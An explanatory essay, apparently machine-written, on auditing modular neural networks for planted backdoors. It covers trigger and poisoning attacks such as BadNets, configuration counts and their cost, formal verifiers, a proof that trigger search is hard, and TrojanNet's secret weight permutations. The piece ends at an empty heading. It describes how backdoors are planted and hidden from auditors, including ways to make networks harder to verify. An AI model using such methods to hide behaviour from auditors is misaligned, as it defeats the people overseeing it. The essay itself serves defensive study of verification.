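# Checking modular neural networks for hidden backdoors, and what it costs to check every configuration

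## Backdoors, modular models and the number of configurations

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that somebody has planted in a neural network to appear only under a condition they chose. Otherwise the network works normally. In most published cases, the condition is a pattern in the input, called a trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign or an odd phrase in a message. The auditor in these cases has a single network to examine.

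Many current models consist of parts that run in different combinations, and each combination is in effect a separate network. A backdoor can depend on which parts are running, so an auditor who wants to be certain that the model has none must check every combination. This is called exhaustive verification. Whether it is feasible depends on how many combinations there are and how long each check takes.

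### A bright pixel and a yellow sticker

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard example in *BadNets*. They started with a small network that classifies handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They added a single bright pixel to the bottom right corner of some training images, gave those images false labels and retrained the network, once for each of the 90 pairs of true and false digits. The error rate on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some versions it fell slightly. On images with the bright pixel, the network gave the false label more than 99.9% of the time.

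Their next experiment used photographs of American road signs. A yellow square about the size of a Post-it note made the altered network classify 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A buyer typically tests the network on images held back from training and accepts it if its accuracy is high enough. None of those images has the bright pixel or the sticker, so the test measures only the network's normal behaviour, and a larger test set of the same kind would miss the backdoor too. Researchers therefore report two numbers for a backdoored model. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) defines them as benign accuracy (how often the model is right on clean inputs) and attack success rate (the share of triggered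 inputs that produce the planted result). An attacker wants both to be high, but the buyer's test measures only benign accuracy.

Gu and colleagues describe a backdoored network as two networks, one that does the task and one that detects the trigger, plus a final step that overrides the first whenever the second detects the trigger. Their attacker could not deliver that arrangement, because the customer had specified the network's structure and would notice an extra piece. The attacker had to use training to build the detector into the original network's weights (the numbers that a network learns). This restriction is weaker in a modular model, where extra pieces are normal.

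Before BadNets, Geigel hid a malicious payload in a network's weights in 2013, to be released by a particular input sequence, according to the history in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). The US standards agency NIST (2025) credits BadNets with the first backdoor attack through poisoned training data, and most later work descends from it. The conditions that trigger backdoors have since grown more varied. *LoRAScan* (2026) lists language-model backdoors that respond to a topic or to a stated year, and others that need several separate phrases to be present at once, so that any incomplete set looks harmless. *You Are the Trigger* also cites a backdoor that activates when a later owner fine-tunes the model (trains it further for a new task), so the trigger is a change to the model rather than a pattern in its input.

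### Three ways in

Poisoned training data is the most common way to plant a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on the problem, cites attacks that reached high success rates with as little as 0.005% of the training data poisoned. Nobody inspects a web-scale dataset closely enough to rule out poisoning at that level.

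An attacker who has the finished weights can edit them directly, without tampering with the training data. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) studies this attack. The remaining route is to supply a compromised component: a pre-trained model, an add-on, or the code that defines the network's structure. Human review is weak protection against backdoors in the structure. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a user study by Langford and colleagues in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a piece inserted into a network's design.

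Retraining a supplied model does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of their backdoored road-sign network on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than an equivalent network without a backdoor. The backdoor was weaker but still lowered accuracy to 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

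Li and colleagues order these situations by what the customer still controls. A customer who takes only a dataset from a stranger still controls the training and the model. One who rents a stranger's training platform no longer controls the training, and one who takes a finished model controls little beyond how it is used. Modular models make this last situation more likely, and it can arise several times in one model because each part may come from a different supplier.

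### Modules, configurations and subnetworks

A module is a part of a model that one can include, leave out or swap. In *Modular Deep Learning*, Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023) use the word broadly, so a module may be a whole copy of a model, one of its layers, or a small set of extra weights. In their account, a modular network also needs a routing function, which selects which modules run, and an aggregation function, which combines their outputs.

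A configuration is a choice of modules or settings that determines which part of the larger network runs. That part is called the subnetwork. For example, if a model has a shared core and three optional modules A, B and C, then "A and C on, B off" is a configuration, and its subnetwork is the core together with A and C. An accuracy test run with B off gives no evidence about what the model does with B on.

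Pfeiffer and colleagues separate hard routing, in which each module is either active or inactive, from soft routing, in which every module contributes in proportion to a continuous score. Hard routing gives a finite list of configurations, but with soft routing an auditor has to prove something about a whole range of mixtures. Some designs do both, choosing a few modules and then blending their outputs by score. Counting the possible selections in these designs understates the work, since each selection still covers a range of blends.

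### Who chooses the configuration

In a mixture-of-experts model, the input determines the configuration, so nobody picks it in advance. The model has layers that contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that runs a few of them for each token (a word or a piece of a word). The configuration can therefore change from one token to the next. An auditor with the weights can work out which experts will run for a given sentence, but cannot list all the sentences that people will write. The person writing the input has some influence over which experts run, and that person may be the attacker.

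In other modular models, the user chooses the modules. An adapter is a small set of weight changes that specialises a base model, say for legal writing or a particular language, and users download adapters and load them in whatever combination they like. The makers of the base model and the adapters may never learn which combination a user has loaded.

When a company cuts a model down to fit a phone, or stores its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, the deployer chooses the configuration. This is the easiest case for an auditor, because the deployer knows exactly what will run and can tell the auditor. The auditor still has to check the version that ships. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes backdoors that work at one numerical precision and not at another, so a proof about the theoretical model may not hold for the network on the device. The surrounding software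 can also matter. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), a backdoor tied to one coding tool's set-up had a success rate of zero when the same model ran in a different one.

Finally, someone with a secret key can choose the configuration. The key might be a particular reordering of the weights that turns one working network into another. The auditor may not know that a second configuration exists. To check every configuration, the auditor would have to try every possible key, since only the adversary knows which ones work.

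How much an auditor has to check depends on who or what chooses the configuration. If a deployer commits to one configuration and the auditor can confirm it, the auditor only has to check that one, however many others are possible. If users choose, the auditor can publish a list of approved combinations and warn against the rest, but this only works to the extent that users follow the list. If a router or a secret key chooses, the auditor has to check every configuration except those that someone can prove will never be used.

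NIST notes that backdoor attacks ordinarily require control of data both in training, to plant the behaviour, and in use, to present the trigger. When the trigger is a configuration that a user or deployer selects, the attacker may not need control in use, because a customer can activate the backdoor by unknowingly loading the wrong pair of adapters.

### Counting configurations

If a model has n modules and each can be on or off independently, it has 2^n configurations, because every new module doubles the number. Three modules give 8 and ten give 1,024. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide for software testers, includes the example of a word processor with ten text effects, such as bold and subscript, which can be combined in 1,024 ways. It also covers the fact that some effects exclude each other. Ruling out one incompatible pair cuts 1,024 to 768. Constraints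 like this seldom change the order of magnitude.

If exactly k of the n modules run, there are C(n,k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!) configurations, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For example, choosing 2 of 6 modules gives C(6,2) = 15 configurations.

When choices are independent, the number of configurations is the product of the number of options for each choice. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of an application that must work with 3 operating systems, 2 browsers, 2 network protocols, 2 processors and 3 databases, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 72 platforms. The same rule applies to the layers of a network. If each of 4 layers runs 2 of its 6 modules, there are 15 possible pairs per layer, so the model has 15 × 15 × 15 × 15 = 50,625 configurations, although it contains only 24 modules. Real mixture-of-experts models have far more experts and layers, and therefore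 far more configurations.

These counts cover all conceivable configurations, and a trained router may never produce most of them. An auditor cannot exclude a configuration without proving that it never occurs, because that is a claim about every possible input.

### What the count costs

The time for a complete check follows from one line of arithmetic:

total time = configurations × time per check ÷ machines

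A model with 32 on/off switches has 2^32 = 4,294,967,296 configurations. If each takes one second to check, a single machine needs about 136 years to check them all. No check depends on another, so 1,000 machines can split the work and finish in about 50 days. That is expensive but possible for an organisation that cares enough. Adding ten more switches multiplies the number of configurations by 1,024, and the same 1,000 machines then need 139 years.

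| On/off switches | Configurations | One machine, one second each | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12 days | 17 minutes |
| 32 | 4,294,967,296 | 136 years | 50 days |
| 34 | 17,179,869,184 | 544 years | 199 days |
| 42 | 4,398,046,511,104 | 139,000 years | 139 years |

The row for 34 switches is a familiar example in software testing, and SBA Research (2019) uses it in a tutorial to show why nobody tests every setting. Adding hardware helps little with this kind of growth, because doubling the number of machines makes room for exactly one more switch in the same time. Making the check ten times faster makes room for a little over three.

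Checking only some of the configurations takes less computation, but it may be of little use against a careful attacker. If a backdoor works in just one configuration of the 32-switch model, an auditor who checks a million configurations at random has about a 0.02% chance of including that one. The chance is much higher if the backdoor requires only two or three particular switch settings, so the value of a partial check depends on an assumption about the attacker.

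### Proof and estimate

"Checking" a network can mean running a verifier or a detector. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network for all inputs in a stated set. A detector is a test that estimates whether a model has a backdoor, without proving it.

The annual competition for verifiers shows what the first kind of check involves. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The verifier either proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input that breaks it), or runs out of time or gives up, in which case the auditor learns nothing. The organisers deduct fifteen times as many points for a wrong answer as they award for a right one. They allow six hours for each set of problems, for example 100 problems at 3.6 minutes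 each. If every check on the 32-switch model took 3.6 minutes, 1,000 machines would need about 29 years, and some of the answers would still be "unknown". Ladner and colleagues call neural network verification an open problem even for single networks.

Many verification problems concern whether small changes to one given image can alter its label, whereas a backdoor is a single pattern that works on many images. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) defines the absence of a backdoor to mean that no patch of a given size, placed at the same position on every image, forces a chosen label on more than a given share of images. Their program answers SAFE, UNSAFE or UNKNOWN. A SAFE answer covers patches of that size but not triggers that change from image to image. It is also partly statistical, because the program proves that small random batches of images have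 no working patch, then uses a hypothesis test with a stated error rate to extend the conclusion to images in general. This seems a reasonable compromise, but it makes "verified" a somewhat weaker claim than it would be in mathematics.

Detectors look for symptoms of a backdoor, and Reese and colleagues describe two main families. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, and the other searches backwards for an input pattern that would act as a trigger. Both can raise false alarms, because a badly trained network that keeps confusing two classes looks much like a backdoored one, and this problem persisted throughout the programme. Both can also miss backdoors, which Reese and colleagues say is "always possible". Trust in a detector rests on its record with models whose status the testers already know, and is justified only to the extent that the next backdoor resembles the earlier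 ones.

Large numbers of configurations also make false alarms unmanageable. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean networks would flag about 43 million harmless configurations of the 32-switch model, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

### What the auditor can see

Security researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows, and the same terms can describe auditors. In NIST's definitions, white-box means full knowledge of the system, including its structure and training data. Black-box means little or no knowledge of the system, with at most the ability to send queries and read the answers. Gray-box means partial knowledge, such as knowing the structure but not the weights.

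A white-box auditor can assemble any configuration and run a verifier on it. The verifiers described above need access to the weights, so a black-box auditor can use only detectors that work from queries. In a modular system, the black-box auditor also cannot tell from the answers which configuration produced them, and the provider could change the configuration after the audit.

Even white-box access is incomplete when a secret key selects the configuration. The auditor may have every weight but not the key, and without the key, the dangerous network could be any of the orderings or settings that a key can encode.

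## One small classifier and the price of a single proof

How long it takes to check every configuration depends on how long it takes to check one. In 2022, Pham and Sun timed backdoor checks on small networks that classify handwritten digits. A full check of their smallest network, which had 30 neurons between its input and output, took about half an hour.

### What the verifier has to rule out

The auditor first chooses a trigger size, a target label and a success rate θ. In the experiments, the trigger is a 3×3-pixel patch on a 28×28 greyscale image, the target label is one of the ten digits, and θ is 80% or 90%. A full check has to show that no such patch reaches θ for any of the ten digits.

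The patch can occupy 26 × 26 = 676 positions. If each pixel takes one of 256 grey levels, each position allows 256^9 different patches, or about 4.7 × 10^21. No computer could try them one at a time, so the verifier has to check all of them together.

### Bounding every patch at once

The inner part of the method takes a batch of K images and checks whether any single patch makes the network classify all of them as the target digit. For each patch position, the program keeps the pixels outside the patch unchanged and lets the nine pixels inside take any value from black to white. It then carries this range of inputs through the network, layer by layer, to get a range for each output.

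This technique, called abstract interpretation, replaces exact values with bounds that are certain to contain them. Crude bounds soon become useless. Suppose two neurons both pass on the value x of the same pixel, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third neuron subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a program that tracks only ranges will calculate that it lies between −1 and 1. Pham and Sun use a scheme called DeepPoly, which also stores an upper and a lower bound for each neuron as linear formulas in terms of the neurons in the previous layer. With those formulas, the program can cancel the two copies of x.

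The bounds are still somewhat loose because networks contain non-linear steps. The most popular one, ReLU, outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged, so its graph is a bent line. When the input could have either sign, DeepPoly encloses the bent line between straight ones, and the enclosed region includes values that the network never produces. The bounds can therefore be too wide but never too narrow. If they show that the target digit always scores below some other digit, no patch in that position can make the network classify that image as the target digit.

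The patch has to work on the whole batch, so the program clears a position as soon as it finds one resistant image. If no single image clears the position, the program combines the conditions for all K images, which share the same nine unknown pixels, and passes them to a constraint solver. If the solver finds that the conditions contradict each other, the position is also cleared. Otherwise the solver may return a patch, which the program tests on the real network, since the patch may meet the conditions only because of slack in the bounds. If the patch fails, the program runs a numerical search for a better one.

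The batch is SAFE if the program clears all 676 positions, and UNSAFE if it finds a patch that really works on every image. Otherwise, it is UNKNOWN.

### From a batch to all images

Real backdoors sometimes fail, so a patch could miss one image in a batch and still be a serious threat. The outer part of the method accounts for this by checking many random batches. A patch that works on 90% of images works on all five images in a random batch with probability 0.9^5, or about 59%. If such a patch exists, at most about 41% of batches can be SAFE. If nearly all the batches are SAFE, the auditor has good evidence that no such patch exists. In general, the threshold is 1 − θ^K, where θ is the fraction of images the patch works on and K is the number of images in a batch.

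Pham and Sun decide when to stop with a sequential test, which updates a running score after each batch instead of fixing the number of batches in advance. The score is a ratio that compares how well the results fit a SAFE rate just below the threshold (about 40% here) and one just above it (about 42%). Each SAFE batch multiplies the ratio by about 0.952, and each other batch multiplies it by about 1.034. With error rates of 1%, the program classifies the network as safe for that digit once the ratio falls to 0.01/0.99, and returns UNKNOWN if the ratio rises far enough. It can also stop early and return UNSAFE if a patch from one batch reaches the success rate θ on the full set of 10,000 test images.

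It takes 95 consecutive SAFE batches to reach the limit, and Pham and Sun report 95 batches for the digit 0 on their smallest ReLU network. The digit 2 needed 188 batches, and by the same arithmetic, about 55 of them ended without a proof.

K can be neither too small nor too large. With K = 1, the program only has to find nine pixels that change the label of one image, which is often possible even in a clean network, so few batches are SAFE and the test cannot conclude anything. With K = 10,000, the inner check is likely to run out of time. The threshold 1 − θ^K is also so close to 100% that the test needs very many batches to tell a clean network from a backdoored one. Pham and Sun settled on 5 and 10 after preliminary trials and left a better way of choosing K to future work.

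The table gives the smallest number of batches that can end the test, calculated from Pham and Sun's formula, next to the times they measured for the smallest ReLU network.

| K | θ | Fewest batches | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 95 | 31 min 31 s |
| 10 | 90% | 150 | 46 min 39 s |
| 5 | 80% | 155 | 55 min 44 s |
| 10 | 80% | 206 | 68 min 54 s |

Ruling out weaker backdoors takes longer. Proving that no trigger works on at least 80% of images takes up to twice as long as proving that none works on at least 90%, and neither proof rules out a trigger that works on half of all images.

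### Results on 51 networks

Pham and Sun collected 51 networks, all trained on clean data. Forty-five were small, with three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons each. The other six came from earlier research and were larger, with up to 1,024 neurons in a layer. Three of those six were convolutional networks, a common design for processing images.

They first ran only the inner check, with 100 images and each of the ten digits as the target. The program returned SAFE in 455 of these 510 tasks (89%), including every task on the six larger networks. This is limited evidence of safety, because a batch passes if it contains just one resistant image for each patch position. A patch that worked on 99% of images would still fail on at least one image in about 63% of random batches of 100. The auditor also needs the outer test to rule out a backdoor with a realistic success rate.

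The full check required too much computation to run on all 51 networks, so Pham and Sun chose six. They used a 16-core machine and checked the ten digits in parallel. At K = 5 and θ = 90%, they proved three of the six networks safe for all ten digits and a fourth safe for nine. The smallest ReLU network took an average of half an hour per digit, as shown in the table. A ReLU network with five layers of 50 neurons took 5 hours 42 minutes. All three five-layer networks hit the 10-hour limit in at least one setting, and the one that used the smoother tanh function instead of ReLU hit it in every setting.

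These networks are tiny, and checking time rises steeply with size. In Pham and Sun's analysis, the time for the inner check grows with the cube of the widest layer's size, the square of the number of layers and the number of positions for the patch. Moving the same 3×3 patch from a digit to a 224×224 photograph would multiply the positions by 73, and the larger network that photographs require would increase the time further.

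The program also found working patches for two digits in a small tanh network, at θ = 80%, although nobody had planted a backdoor in it. Pham and Sun suggest that these are universal adversarial perturbations, patterns that happen to fool an ordinary network on most images. An UNSAFE answer therefore shows that a trigger exists but not that somebody put it there, which should matter to an auditor who is about to accuse a supplier, even if it may not matter to a user.

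Finding a planted trigger was much quicker than proving that none existed. Pham and Sun poisoned the training data of another 45 networks, and the backdoor worked in 33 of them. Their search recovered the exact white square in all 33, in about 50 seconds on average. The test was favourable because they searched on images where they already knew the trigger worked. Finding a trigger should still be quicker in general, because a search can stop at the first patch that works, without ruling out every other patch as a proof of absence must.

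### What verifiers can handle in 2026

General-purpose verifiers have improved a lot since then. The leading ones add a method called branch and bound, which *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) describes and extends. When the bounds are too loose for a proof, the verifier picks a ReLU neuron whose input could have either sign and splits the problem into two cases, one for each sign. The neuron is linear in each case, so the bounds tighten. The verifier keeps splitting the cases it has not yet proved.

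Verification has become much faster on one old set of problems. Its networks, each with 300 neurons, advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 verification competition, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, according to Ladner and colleagues.

The competition grew from eight teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 13 tools and 30 sets in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The runner-up solved 3,108, and its developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If AI can produce a competitive verifier that quickly, the cost per check may well keep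 falling.

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but the easiest questions about it concern changes to a single pixel. Transformers, the design behind language models, remain difficult to verify. The two networks in the competition's vision-transformer set have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, because contributors shrank them to make verification possible. Researchers also still test new exact methods on small networks. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for special optimisation hardware, describes a digit classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons as "full-scale".

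The best tool can run out of time even on networks trained to be provably robust. Ladner and colleagues describe a run of α,β-CROWN on six such image classifiers, with 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, including 14% of those for the worst network.

Ladner and colleagues describe no problem sets about backdoors. Part of the reason may be that, until 2026, the standard file format could not express a property involving several runs of the same network. Pham and Sun's inner check needs such a property because it runs the network on K images that share one unknown patch. The new version of the format allows this, so an auditor could in principle run the inner check with a current tool. It would probably run much faster than it did in 2022, but the competition results don't show how much faster.

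No specialised successor to Pham and Sun's program seems to have appeared. Wurm's theoretical study *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (September 2026) still names their program as the verification procedure for this problem.

Modular networks are also difficult for current tools. One competition set concerns databases that look up records with a small tree of networks, in which the first network's output determines which one runs next. The contributors found this switch inconvenient or unsupported in verifiers, so they trained one larger network to do the whole job and submitted that instead. An auditor cannot do this, because a newly trained network might not contain the original's backdoor.

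### Half an hour, four billion times

The model with 32 on/off switches has 2^32 configurations. If each one takes as long as Pham and Sun's smallest ReLU network, the total is:

4,294,967,296 × 31.5 minutes ≈ 257,000 machine-years

A thousand machines would need 257 years. In one year they could cover about 24 switches.

This estimate rests on assumptions that make the auditor's job easier. It assumes that every configuration is a digit classifier with 30 hidden neurons, and that the auditor is looking only for 3×3 patch triggers that work at least 90% of the time. If each check took as long as checking the five-layer ReLU network, the total would be 2.8 million machine-years. The estimate also assumes that every check ends in an answer, although the check on one of the six networks reached the time limit in every setting.

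The programs also make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, the winner had one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, and the tool in fourth place had 94. At a rate of one in 3,373, checking every configuration would produce about 1.3 million such results. The statistical error in Pham and Sun's test is less of a worry, because if only one configuration has a backdoor, the chance of wrongly passing it is about 1%, however many others the auditor checks.

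In other ways the estimate is too pessimistic. It uses the speed of a 2022 program on one 16-core machine. A check that ran 1,000 times faster would cut the total to 257 machine-years, or about three months on 1,000 machines. More importantly, the multiplication treats the configurations as unrelated networks, although they share most of their parts.

### Sharing work between configurations

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to reuse bounds. Two configurations that differ only in the last layer have the same bounds up to that point, so the verifier can compute them once. Suppose a network has 32 layers with one switch in each, and every layer takes the same amount of computation. Checking each configuration separately takes 32 × 2^32 layer computations, while working through the layers as a branching tree takes about 2 × 2^32, which is 16 times fewer. Adding just four switches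 would cancel that reduction, because each switch doubles the number of configurations.

Proving many configurations safe at once could save far more. The verifier already treats a patch pixel as an unknown between black and white, and it could treat a switch as an unknown between off and on, so that one successful proof would cover both settings. If the bounds were too loose, the verifier would split on a switch, as it now splits on a neuron. If it could always finish after fixing 20 of the 32 switches, it would need about a million proofs. At half an hour each, they would take 63 machine-years, or 23 days on 1,000 machines.

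A huge number of cases does not by itself make verification impractical. A network with 300 ReLU neurons could have as many as 2^300 patterns of active and inactive neurons, yet existing verifiers solve each of the aircraft problems in less than two minutes. This is possible because one set of bounds often lets them check an enormous number of patterns at once.

Verifiers can also reuse facts from one case in another. In Zhou and colleagues' method, if a verifier proves the property whenever neurons A and B are both inactive, it adds a constraint that excludes this combination everywhere else. On 200 problems from networks that sort photographs into 100 classes, this raised the number of proofs from 119 to 125. On a similar set with 200 classes, the number rose from 135 to 140 and the average time halved. For modules, a verifier might prove that no patch works while module 7 is off, which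 would settle half the configurations.

It is unclear how far these savings would extend to modules. Switching a neuron changes one number, whereas switching a module can change a whole layer, so bounds that cover both settings may be too wide to prove anything. The experiments on neurons make savings for modules plausible but do not measure them. The 257,000-year figure is therefore best read as the time the naive method would take. A complete check could take far less time for a model whose modules have small, regular effects.

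### Why finding a trigger is harder than checking one

Wurm's paper addresses how much a cleverer method could achieve in general. It classifies problems by the logical form of the question. "Is there an image in this range that the network gets wrong?" is a "there exists" question, and producing such an image proves that the answer is yes. Problems whose "yes" answers can be proved this way, with an example that can be checked, make up the class NP. Certifying robustness means answering the opposite question, "Does the network get all the images in this range right?" That question belongs to the class co-NP, where a single counterexample proves that the answer is no.

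The search for a backdoor combines the two forms, because it means determining whether there exists a trigger that makes the network give the target label for all images. Even after someone produces a trigger, all the images must still be checked to complete the proof. Questions of this form make up the class Sigma-2, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Each level allows one more alternation between "exists" and "for all".

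Wurm proves that the trigger problem is Sigma-2-complete for ReLU networks. This means that it is in Sigma-2 and is as hard as any problem there, because every one of them can be translated into it in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). In his version, which differs slightly from Pham and Sun's, the patch has a fixed position, its pixels take a finite number of values, such as 256 grey levels, and the trigger must work on every input in a stated set.

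Membership in the class is the easy half of the proof. A trigger is a short list of values, so one can guess it. Checking whether a fixed network then meets the required condition on all images is in co-NP.

For the other half, Wurm starts from the problem of deciding whether some setting of true/false variables u makes a formula true for every setting of other variables v, which is known to be Sigma-2-complete. He writes the formula's negation as a list of m clauses, all of which must hold for the negation to be true. He then builds a ReLU network whose main output counts how many clauses hold. The patch pixels stand for u, and the rest of the image stands for v. A second output, for the target label, always equals m − ½. The target label therefore wins exactly when at least one clause fails, which means the original formula is true. So a patch works on every image if and only if the corresponding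 u makes the formula true for every v.

For example, take the two clauses "u or v" and "u or not v". If u is false, one of them fails whatever v is, so the count never exceeds 1. The second output is 1½, so the network always gives the target label. This makes a patch pixel set to 0 a perfect trigger. If the pixel is 1, both clauses hold, the count is 2 and the network gives the ordinary label. Wurm also has to show that in-between pixel values elsewhere in the image cannot make the count wrong, and he designs the network so that no such value scores higher than the nearest combination of zeros and ones.

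The theorem implies that an auditor probably cannot settle every trigger problem with polynomially many queries (say n² or n³ for a network of size n), even to a perfect robustness verifier that answers at once. A scheme that did so would place a Sigma-2-complete problem in a lower class, the problems solvable in polynomial time with the help of an NP solver. The polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to that level, and further alternations would add no difficulty. Most complexity theorists think the hierarchy does not collapse, although nobody has proved it. Pham and Sun's program does not contradict the theorem, because it is allowed to answer UNKNOWN.

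The proof relies on the finite alphabet. If a patch pixel can take any real value, setting it to ½ makes both "u" and "not u" count as false, which no true/false assignment can do. Wurm gives a formula for which the puzzle has no solution but the network has a trigger of this kind. It is an open question whether the version with real values is also Sigma-2-hard. Wurm suggests that, for the same reason, detectors that search over continuous values may report triggers that nobody planted. Pham and Sun also let the pixels vary continuously, but their SAFE answers still hold, because if no patch with continuous values works, no patch with 256 grey levels works either.

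### Adding the choice of configuration

Wurm does not discuss modules, but his argument extends to them. The derivation below starts from his proof.

For a modular model, the question is whether there exist a configuration and a trigger that make the network give the target label for every image. The two "exists" steps count as one, because a single guess can supply both the configuration and the trigger. Once they are fixed, the network is fixed too, and checking all images is a co-NP question as before. The problem therefore stays in Sigma-2. It also remains Sigma-2-complete, because a model with only one configuration is a special case.

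The search is still much larger, because 32 switches and 2^72 possible patches in each position give 2^104 pairs of configuration and patch. The complexity class describes how difficulty grows in the worst case and is too coarse to reflect this difference.

The configuration can make a problem harder even when the input contains no trigger. Suppose an auditor fears only that some choice of modules makes the model give every image the same label. For a single network, checking this is a co-NP problem. With modules, the question becomes "is there a configuration such that for all images...", which has the Sigma-2 form. It is also Sigma-2-complete, which we can show by replacing the patch in Wurm's network with modules, one for each u variable, that add 1 when on and nothing when off.

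This argument depends on the switches having a finite number of settings. If an adversary can instead choose continuous mixing weights, the unknown weights multiply unknown values inside the network, so the problem is no longer linear. Wurm shows that a related question, whether small errors in a network's weights can push it into an unsafe state, falls in a complexity class based on polynomial equations over the real numbers. That class contains NP. The result holds even for networks with no non-linear steps, for which the usual verification questions are easy.

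### Hard problems with easy cases

Sigma-2-completeness describes the worst case. Wurm points out that such a problem may still have easy instances, and Pham and Sun's half-hour proofs are examples. (Backdoors that cryptography can hide from every efficient test are a separate matter.) The difficulty also depends on how the network was trained. Pham and Sun's inner check took 194 minutes on an ordinary convolutional network, but 111 minutes on one with the same structure trained for provable robustness. A buyer could reasonably ask suppliers to train modules this way.

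A hostile supplier could instead make a network harder to verify. One problem set in the 2026 competition uses ReluSplitter, a tool that does this by rewriting a network without changing the function it computes. The tool was designed to create tougher tests for verifiers, but a supplier could use it too, so an auditor cannot assume that the networks submitted for inspection are typical.

The auditor's obvious defence is to reject any network that the verifier cannot finish checking. This puts the burden on the supplier, but it also rejects networks from honest suppliers. All of Pham and Sun's 51 networks were trained on clean data, yet the inner check failed to clear 55 of the 510 tasks. Across billions of configurations, such a strict rule would reject almost any modular model not designed for verification from the start.

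## A second network hidden behind a secret permutation

A model with 32 switches has billions of configurations, but the auditor knows what they are. In *TrojanNet*, Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020) built networks with an extra configuration that a buyer would have no reason to suspect. The weights do a public task, such as recognising traffic signs, until a program rearranges them into a secret order that makes them do a different task, such as identifying people.

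This backdoor activates only when the weights are put in a particular order. No input image can trigger it, so testing the network on more images cannot reveal it.

### One set of weights, two tasks

A weight's position determines which input it multiplies, and so affects what the neuron computes. Suppose a neuron has the weights 2, −1 and 3 and receives the inputs 1, 0 and 2. It computes 2×1 − 1×0 + 3×2 = 8. With the weights in the order −1, 3, 2, it computes −1×1 + 3×0 + 2×2 = 3. Such a rearrangement is called a permutation. Applying one to every layer produces a network that contains the same numbers but behaves quite differently.

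Guo and colleagues trained each network on both tasks together, so that the weights suited the public task in one order and the secret task in the other. The two tasks use all the same weights but share none of the visual features that a network learns to recognise. The adjustments for the secret task affect the public task like slight random noise.

A full list of the new positions would be as large as the network and hard to conceal, so the method uses a short key instead. A pseudo-random generator (a program that expands a short number into a long, random-looking sequence) turns the key into a permutation for each layer. The key can be a few hundred bits long, or a password that someone can memorise.

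The sender trains the network and publishes it, and the receiver uses the key to recover the secret network. An inspector tries to find out whether the published network contains a secret one. The inspector has the network's structure and all its weights but not the key, and may also guess the secret task and collect labelled examples of it.

If the sender had trained the network to do both tasks in its normal order, the inspector could find the secret task by testing for each of the handful of tasks likely to worry a customer. With a permutation, those tests fail, because the network in its normal order does no better at the secret task than a random network.

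### Counting orders and counting keys

A layer of n weights has n! possible orders. Ten weights have 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and checking one per second would take six weeks. A hundred weights have about 9 × 10^157. Factorials grow faster than powers of two, and a layer of 13 weights has more orders than the 32-switch model has configurations. One layer of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, can have 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 = 36,864 weights. Guo and colleagues put the number of orders for that layer at about 1.21 × 10^152,336.

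Some of these orders are equivalent, because swapping two neurons along with all their connections doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of ten neurons with ten inputs each has 100 weights, and its neurons can be arranged in 10! ways. Dividing 9 × 10^157 by 10! still leaves about 3 × 10^151 orders, so this hardly helps the inspector.

Knowing how the receiver generates the permutation helps much more, because the receiver can produce only the orders that some key generates. Guo and colleagues' code uses the PyTorch software library to generate permutations from a starting number, or seed. *torch.manual_seed* accepts seeds of up to 64 bits, so one seed can select from at most 2^64 permutations, or about 1.8 × 10^19.

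| What the inspector must search | Possibilities | 1,000 machines, one second each |
|---|---|---|
| A list of common passwords | 1,000,000 | 17 minutes |
| Six lowercase letters | 308,915,776 | 3.6 days |
| Eight lowercase letters | 208,827,064,576 | 6.6 years |
| 64-bit seeds | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 million years |
| 256-bit keys | 1.2 × 10^77 | 3.7 × 10^66 years |
| All orders of one ResNet50 layer | 1.2 × 10^152,336 | 3.8 × 10^152,325 years |

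An inspector can test a key without a verifier by rearranging the weights and running some labelled images through the network. For a task with ten classes, a wrong key should give about 10% accuracy and the right one over 90%, so 50 images are enough to tell them apart. The test probably takes much less than a second. A short password is therefore a serious weakness for the sender, but a random key of a few hundred bits makes the search infeasible.

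### EXISTS-PERM

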